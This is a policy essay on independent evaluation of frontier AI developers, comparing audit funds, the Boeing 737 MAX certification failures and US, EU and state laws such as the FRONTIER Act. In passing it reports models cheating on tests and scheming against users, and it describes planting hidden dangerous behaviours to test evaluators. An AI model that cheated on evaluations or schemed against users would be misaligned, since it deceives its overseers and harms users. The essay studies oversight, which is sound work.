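Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer pay 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a shared fund. A nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. At 2025 spending levels, this would have cost a company about as much as a large American firm pays for its financial audit.

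METR's November assessment of Anthropic took about 27 weeks of one person's time. If a week costs $10,000 including overheads, even the lower figure of $10 million would pay for about 37 assessments of that size. Money is evidently available, and the dispute is about who directs it. Anthropic's planned spending on the partnership with Accenture averages $200 million a year, at least four times what the largest spender would have been asked to pay into the fund.

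A voluntary pool would be fragile. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, could start their proposed pool and provide the first money. Kalkar and colleagues point to Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what users may post. Meta put $130 million into a trust and cannot take it back, but the board still relies on Meta to top it up. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore make the fees compulsory and keep both companies and evaluators out of the fund's governance.

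Under this proposal, evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a test plan, and a committee would choose among the bids. A company could object to the choice only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. The fund would pay evaluators for completing stages of the work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

Assigning auditors worked in Gujarat partly because there were plenty of them. Between 34 and 42 firms took part each year, and measuring pollution is a standard skill. Brundage and colleagues named only four private specialists in dangerous-capability evaluation. After excluding any that had a conflict of interest, lacked the right expertise or were already busy, a committee might have one left. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs. That would suit evaluations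 of AI companies, but it would also give the evaluator more time to become attached to the client.

Paying for accuracy would be harder to copy in AI evaluation. Pollution has a true level that someone else can measure again a week later, but two honest AI evaluators can get different results from the same model, as METR and AISI did when they measured how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. A bonus for matching a second team would give evaluators a reason to run the most predictable tests and avoid unusual ones that might reveal something new.

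Kalkar and colleagues recommend slipping simulated cases with known answers into evaluators' ordinary work, as some forensic laboratories do to test their staff. For AI, an accreditor could train a model to have a hidden dangerous behavior, submit it for evaluation like any other model, and see which evaluators found the behavior. This would measure skill and honesty together, although a planted behavior may be easier to find than an unintended one.

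Without such checks, accreditation is the weakest of these remedies. Gujarat's old system had certified auditors, compulsory rotation and the threat of being struck off, yet auditors still falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. Koivula and Tlaie also want AI evaluators to rotate, which may help with personal attachments but does little if a company chooses each replacement.

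An independent verification organisation would be a licensed body that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to a particular version and use of the system, and bar these organisations from selling advice to the companies they assess. A separate body would grant the licences and re-examine a sample of the organisations' work, much as the engineering colleges repeated the auditors' readings. Some American states have begun to legislate for such organisations, but many of the supporting bodies do not exist yet.

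The licence alone would not solve the problem, because credit rating agencies also had official approval. If developers may choose any licensed organisation, the licence could make a lenient evaluator look more trustworthy than it is. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than the public. Its example is New York City's compulsory audits of AI hiring tools, which were apparently too narrow to change much of what employers did. Some people proposing these plans also have a stake in them. Chowdhury's evaluation company, for example, could earn fees from the kind of fund she and her colleagues propose.

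Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models. Rivals have the expertise and no reason to be lenient. But the antipsychotic trials show that a company's tests can be biased against a rival's product, and Curi reports that some people think the competition is too fierce for companies to agree to the idea. Rivals might be more useful as critics of published tests than as testers.

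### Researchers whom no company chose

Neither Northpointe nor Epic chose the people who produced the best-known outside findings about their products. AI developers likewise don't choose the researchers who test their models uninvited, but those researchers work under the developers' terms of service. Adan and colleagues note that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. To find out whether a model's safeguards hold, a researcher tries to get round them, which can look exactly like an attack.

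In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts, provided the researchers act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. They suggested that an independent body could decide who qualifies, so that a company couldn't withhold protection from its critics. That year, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from digital copyright law for this kind of research. It reasoned that the main obstacle was the companies' control of their platforms, which an exemption would not change.

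Researchers who find a flaw also need a way to report it. In a later paper, *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and others surveyed twelve systems for reporting flaws in AI. Only three let people report anonymously, and nine allowed public disclosure. Many researchers did not know where to send a report. If a flaw affected several companies' models, they usually had to fill in a separate form for each, with 7 to 53 fields.

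Legal protection for uninvited researchers would cost far less than the other remedies and help many more people than a fund could employ. The main danger is that a criminal caught attacking a model could claim to be a researcher. Disclosure rules would help tell the two apart, since a criminal has little reason to report a weakness promptly and in private. But uninvited researchers can check only a company's claims about its released products, so they can't replace evaluators with inside access.

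### Evaluators' own leanings

Dependence on a developer pushes an evaluator towards reassurance, but some other pressures push towards alarm. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, observes that many prominent evaluators share funders with groups that campaign for governments to require evaluations. Those groups are, in effect, campaigning for their sister organisations' income. Leicht expects opponents of regulation to use this connection, whether or not it has ever changed a result.

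Leicht also argues that evaluators have a reason to look for dramatic results. A finding that a model schemed against its users in 1 per cent of trials makes nearly as good a headline as a finding that it did so in half of them. Alarming results can also advertise a product, so an evaluator could please its donors, the press and its client with the same demonstration, while a careful study of how often the behaviour occurs in normal use might get little attention.

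METR's four reviews give little support to the complaint that evaluators with ties to effective altruism exaggerate danger. In all four, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low or very low. Shared beliefs may have more influence on which questions evaluators ask than on their answers. An evaluator can be fair and still leave out questions that its donors and friends don't think about. Kalkar and colleagues object that the field concentrates on catastrophic risks and neglects the more common harms that AI does in workplaces and public services.

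Evaluators can also have personal ties to the developers they evaluate. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. People also move between developers and evaluators. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. Koivula and Tlaie worry about moves in the other direction, since an evaluator who hopes for a job at a company may go easy on it. They add that developers' former employees often still hold shares they can't yet sell.

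AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and that people who have built these models are well suited to test them. This is true, and a ban on everyone with a former colleague or a spouse in the industry would exclude many of the best evaluators. Narrower rules would exclude fewer of them. Kalkar and colleagues support removing people from an assessment if they or their immediate family hold shares in the company. A waiting period before evaluators could take a job at a company they had assessed would address some of the remaining conflicts of interest, though it would make evaluation a less attractive career.

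It is easier to regulate an evaluator's financial ties than its beliefs about AI. Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluators will have such beliefs and ask only that they don't settle the findings in advance. One way to test this would be for two teams with opposite expectations to agree on a test, and on what each possible result would mean, before either runs it. Leicht suggests that evaluations should also end in a plain recommendation, ranging from unrestricted release to no release. Evaluators have mostly avoided this, partly because they have little say over releases. But over several years, a record of such recommendations would show which evaluators had raised false alarms and which had missed real dangers.

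## Government testing, delegated approval and legal duties

A developer can release a model even if an outside evaluator recommends against it. A government can change that by testing systems itself, by supervising the developer's staff as they do the checks, or by legally requiring developers to let outsiders assess their systems. Aviation regulators have relied on manufacturers' staff for decades, and the Boeing 737 MAX case shows why they do this and how it can fail.

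### What the aviation regulator left to Boeing

In the United States, an airliner cannot carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved its design. The FAA lets large manufacturers set up units of their own employees who approve much of the work on its behalf. When Boeing was developing the MAX, its unit had about 1,500 members, and roughly 45 FAA staff oversaw them. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

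Boeing's engineers also knew the aircraft better than anyone at the agency. The American system, including delegation, had an excellent safety record. In the ten years to March 2019, accidents on US passenger airlines killed one passenger.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down automatically. At first MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty sensor could now set it off in ordinary flight.

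By late 2016 the FAA had handed 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing's unit. Important facts about MCAS failed to reach the right people at the agency:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. A House committee later found that four members of Boeing's unit knew about the test and did not tell the FAA.
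- Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents describing the more powerful version of MCAS. The agency's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they did not.
- Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who set training requirements agreed, believing that it still acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived them. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud the next year.

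In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after its MCAS flight-control software repeatedly forced the nose down, killing 189 people. FAA staff then estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its working life. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, killing 157.

Delegation doesn't explain all of this, because the FAA itself made the decisions about the manual and about letting the plane keep flying after the first crash. But delegation left the agency with few people who could put the facts together. An international panel of regulators found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other. The panel thought the agency would probably have examined MCAS more closely if its technical staff had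 known the details.

### What the 2020 law changed

Congress kept delegation but tried to fix how information reaches the FAA. Under a law passed in December 2020, the FAA approves each new member of a manufacturer's unit. Members may speak to the agency directly, and managers who pressure them face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that act without a pilot's command. For the most critical new features, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating the work.

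In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the unit members who responded perceived potential undue pressure. An expert panel set up under the new law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced, but not removed, the opportunities for retaliation.

No AI company's staff hold a position like this, because a government can delegate only an approval it has the power to withhold. AI developers in the United States have more freedom than Boeing had, since they need no approval to release a model. If Congress required approval, regulators would find it hard to avoid delegating some of it, for the same reasons of volume and expertise. President Trump made a version of this argument in September when he told reporters that it is hard for an outsider to "get into these models", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

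Two parts of the Boeing case would apply directly to AI developers. Boeing made MCAS more powerful after first describing it to the regulator, much as a developer may keep training a model after the safety tests. A duty to report such changes would be a small burden. The protected line to the regulator would also help, because after the dismissals at OpenAI, staff would have less to fear if they could lawfully take a concern to a government engineer.

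### Government testers in Britain and the United States

AISI, part of the UK's science and technology department, tests models before release, as does its American counterpart. Both look for ways around safeguards and tell developers what they find. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI credits this work with concrete improvements to its systems. But developers give both institutes access under voluntary agreements and may decline, as Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests showed.

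The American institute is the weaker of the two. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. If each tester costs $400,000 a year including equipment and overheads, CAISSI's budget pays for 25 people and leaves nothing for computing. In April its director lost the job within days of being hired. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has been standing in since.

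CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Government testers have no product to sell, but their employers have interests in the result. In October The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Critics quoted by ABC News fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, and the move could have both effects.

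Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has two jobs that conflict. He coordinates federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI, and he chairs the task force that agrees safety deadlines with the companies. A finding that the leading American model is unsafe would help him in the second job but hurt him in the first. Intelligence agencies may also want models that are good at breaking into computers. None of this shows that anyone has changed a result, but it is a reason for the government to publish its reports and for others to repeat its tests.

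American car regulators use a stronger form of direct testing. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, but the regulator also buys cars from ordinary dealers, so manufacturers can't send it specially prepared ones. It crashes these cars and can order a recall. An AI institute could test released products the same way without asking permission. It would still need the developer's help to test a model before release or with its safeguards off.

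### The European Union's powers

The European Union has gone further than Britain or the United States in making access compulsory. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents do not establish compliance or if it needs to investigate a serious risk. It can demand access to the model, including the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

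The Act does not itself require developers to hire outside evaluators. That commitment is in the code of practice, which developers may sign as a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each serious risk, as well as testing it themselves. There are two exceptions:

- The developer can show that the model is as safe as, or safer than, one already assessed for that risk.
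- The developer has searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception is meant to save scarce evaluators from retesting minor updates, and the second to prevent a shortage of evaluators from blocking a release. Both aims are sensible, but the developer makes the comparison under the first and runs the search for evaluators under the second. A developer that offered low fees, little access and strict limits on publishing might truthfully report that nobody suitable had applied. The Commission could discourage this by publishing the terms a developer had offered whenever it relied on the second exception.

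Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. A developer that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act, and has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

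SB 53 does not require an outside evaluation, so a developer can lawfully report that no outsider took part. An earlier draft required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The law still makes it harder for developers to stay silent about outside evaluation, because readers can now hold a missing one against them. It also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the state a way to punish a misleading system card.

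New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it close to California's law. It requires incident reports within 72 hours, creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It doesn't require outside audits either.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require outside assessment and override much of this state law. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as awaiting action in committee. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the bill's duties increase with the size of the developer.

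| Developer | Threshold | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo an independent audit every year |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment |

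The annual auditor would check whether a developer had complied with its framework. If Halden's framework required more safeguards once its model completed 12 break-in tasks, the auditor could check whether Halden had counted correctly. But the government's minimum requirements, or Halden's verification organisation if Halden were very large, would determine whether 12 was the right number.

That organisation would have access to unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

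This would give outside findings more force than any American law now does, but the government would have much less power than the FAA or the drug regulator has. A developer would not need approval before releasing a model, and the government would have to justify any order to stop it. The standard for safeguards is also loose. They must be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the standard would permit more risk from a model with greater expected benefits. Developers are optimistic about benefits, and a verification organisation would have to decide how far to accept their estimates.

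Each very large developer would also choose its own verification organisation, which encourages developers to look for a lenient one, as happened with credit ratings. The bill addresses this risk through licensing, government oversight and a yearly report to Congress on whether the organisations are independent of the industry.

Freedman and Hadfield support the bill in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026). They argue that the public learned of the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that compulsory verification would build expertise outside the companies and give insurers something to rely on. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes this kind of verification. They write that Boeing would not decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem was ready to fly. The MAX is an awkward precedent for that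 comparison because Boeing's staff approved so much of it, although the FAA had the power to ground the plane and used it.

The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. Its sponsors name the California and New York laws, and one in Illinois, as targets. An earlier House proposal would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). One national standard is easier to follow than fifty state standards, but if Congress adopted a weak one, or the responsible agency enforced it badly, no state could fill the gap.

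### Pledges

Much of what companies have promised about outside evaluation is not legally binding. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, a one-page document calling for internal controls, outside evaluators and oversight by an independent board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation. The Accord does mention possible future laws.

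The Accord originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore keep its promise to hire an auditor by signing a contract on 31 December.

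Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November, promising outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body that would test advanced models. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating one. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that stockbrokers fund and a federal regulator supervises. The Authority can fine or expel brokers, which works because the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it. An AI body without that legal backing could test models, but a company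 that disliked the results could leave.

In November Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would go further than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Developers would have to assess risks, allow outside testing and host embedded evaluators, and the government could block risky training. Amodei also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. For now, only Anthropic's voluntary commitments apply, which it can revise.

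| | Status in December 2026 | Outside assessment | Consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | In force; signing the code is voluntary | Required of the code's signatories, with two exceptions | Fines under the Act |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers disclose whether any took place | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Begins 1 January 2027 | Not compulsory | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
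| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Annual audit; continuous for the largest | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| White House Accord | Signed pledge | Auditor hired by 31 December | None announced |
| Paris Call | Signed pledge | "Where appropriate" | None |

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour. Someone also has to make companies fix what the testers find. The pledges are weakest on that point, and the California and New York laws are little better because they mostly punish failures to disclose.

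### Regulatory capture, delay and small developers

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term means regulation that ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control, for instance by burdening smaller competitors. Sacks had welcomed the Accord, under which the same companies supervise themselves.

The accusation does not fit the FRONTIER Act's most expensive duties well, because they apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI. A sponsor quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says the bill covers only a "handful of companies". OpenAI supports the bill and would be among those paying for it, but it would also gain because the bill would free it from stricter state laws. A company's support is therefore a weak reason to reject a bill, though it does justify reading the details closely.

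Capture can also happen when a regulator depends on the companies it oversees, and the Boeing case is closer to this kind. Boeing lobbied for a law that pushed the FAA to delegate more, and Trump signed it about three weeks before the first MAX crashed. An AI regulator that got its information, technical advice and future staff from a few developers would be vulnerable in the same way. Relying only on voluntary pledges doesn't avoid the problem, because the companies then write the rules as well.

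Delay is a more serious objection to approval before release than to audits. Most models would be out of date before a year-long, drug-style review finished. The FRONTIER Act's annual audit would not delay releases, but a developer that updated its model every two months would release about six versions between audits. Continuous assessment by a verification organisation avoids both the delay and the long gaps between checks, but it needs the most staff.

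Governments, developers and verification organisations would all recruit from the same small group of experts. If Congress made assessment compulsory before there were enough evaluators, developers would get hurried or unqualified ones. A law could start with the few largest developers and extend to others as the profession grew. Freedman and Hadfield argue that compulsory assessment would itself attract people to the work. Training them would still take years.

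Small developers have the strongest claim to an exemption, but exempting them by size assumes that danger rises with spending. A small company that trains a very capable model cheaply, or modifies another developer's released model, could fall below every threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official in charge could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending. The sponsors' summary mentions no power to lower them, even though each improvement in training methods lets developers build equally capable models with less computing.
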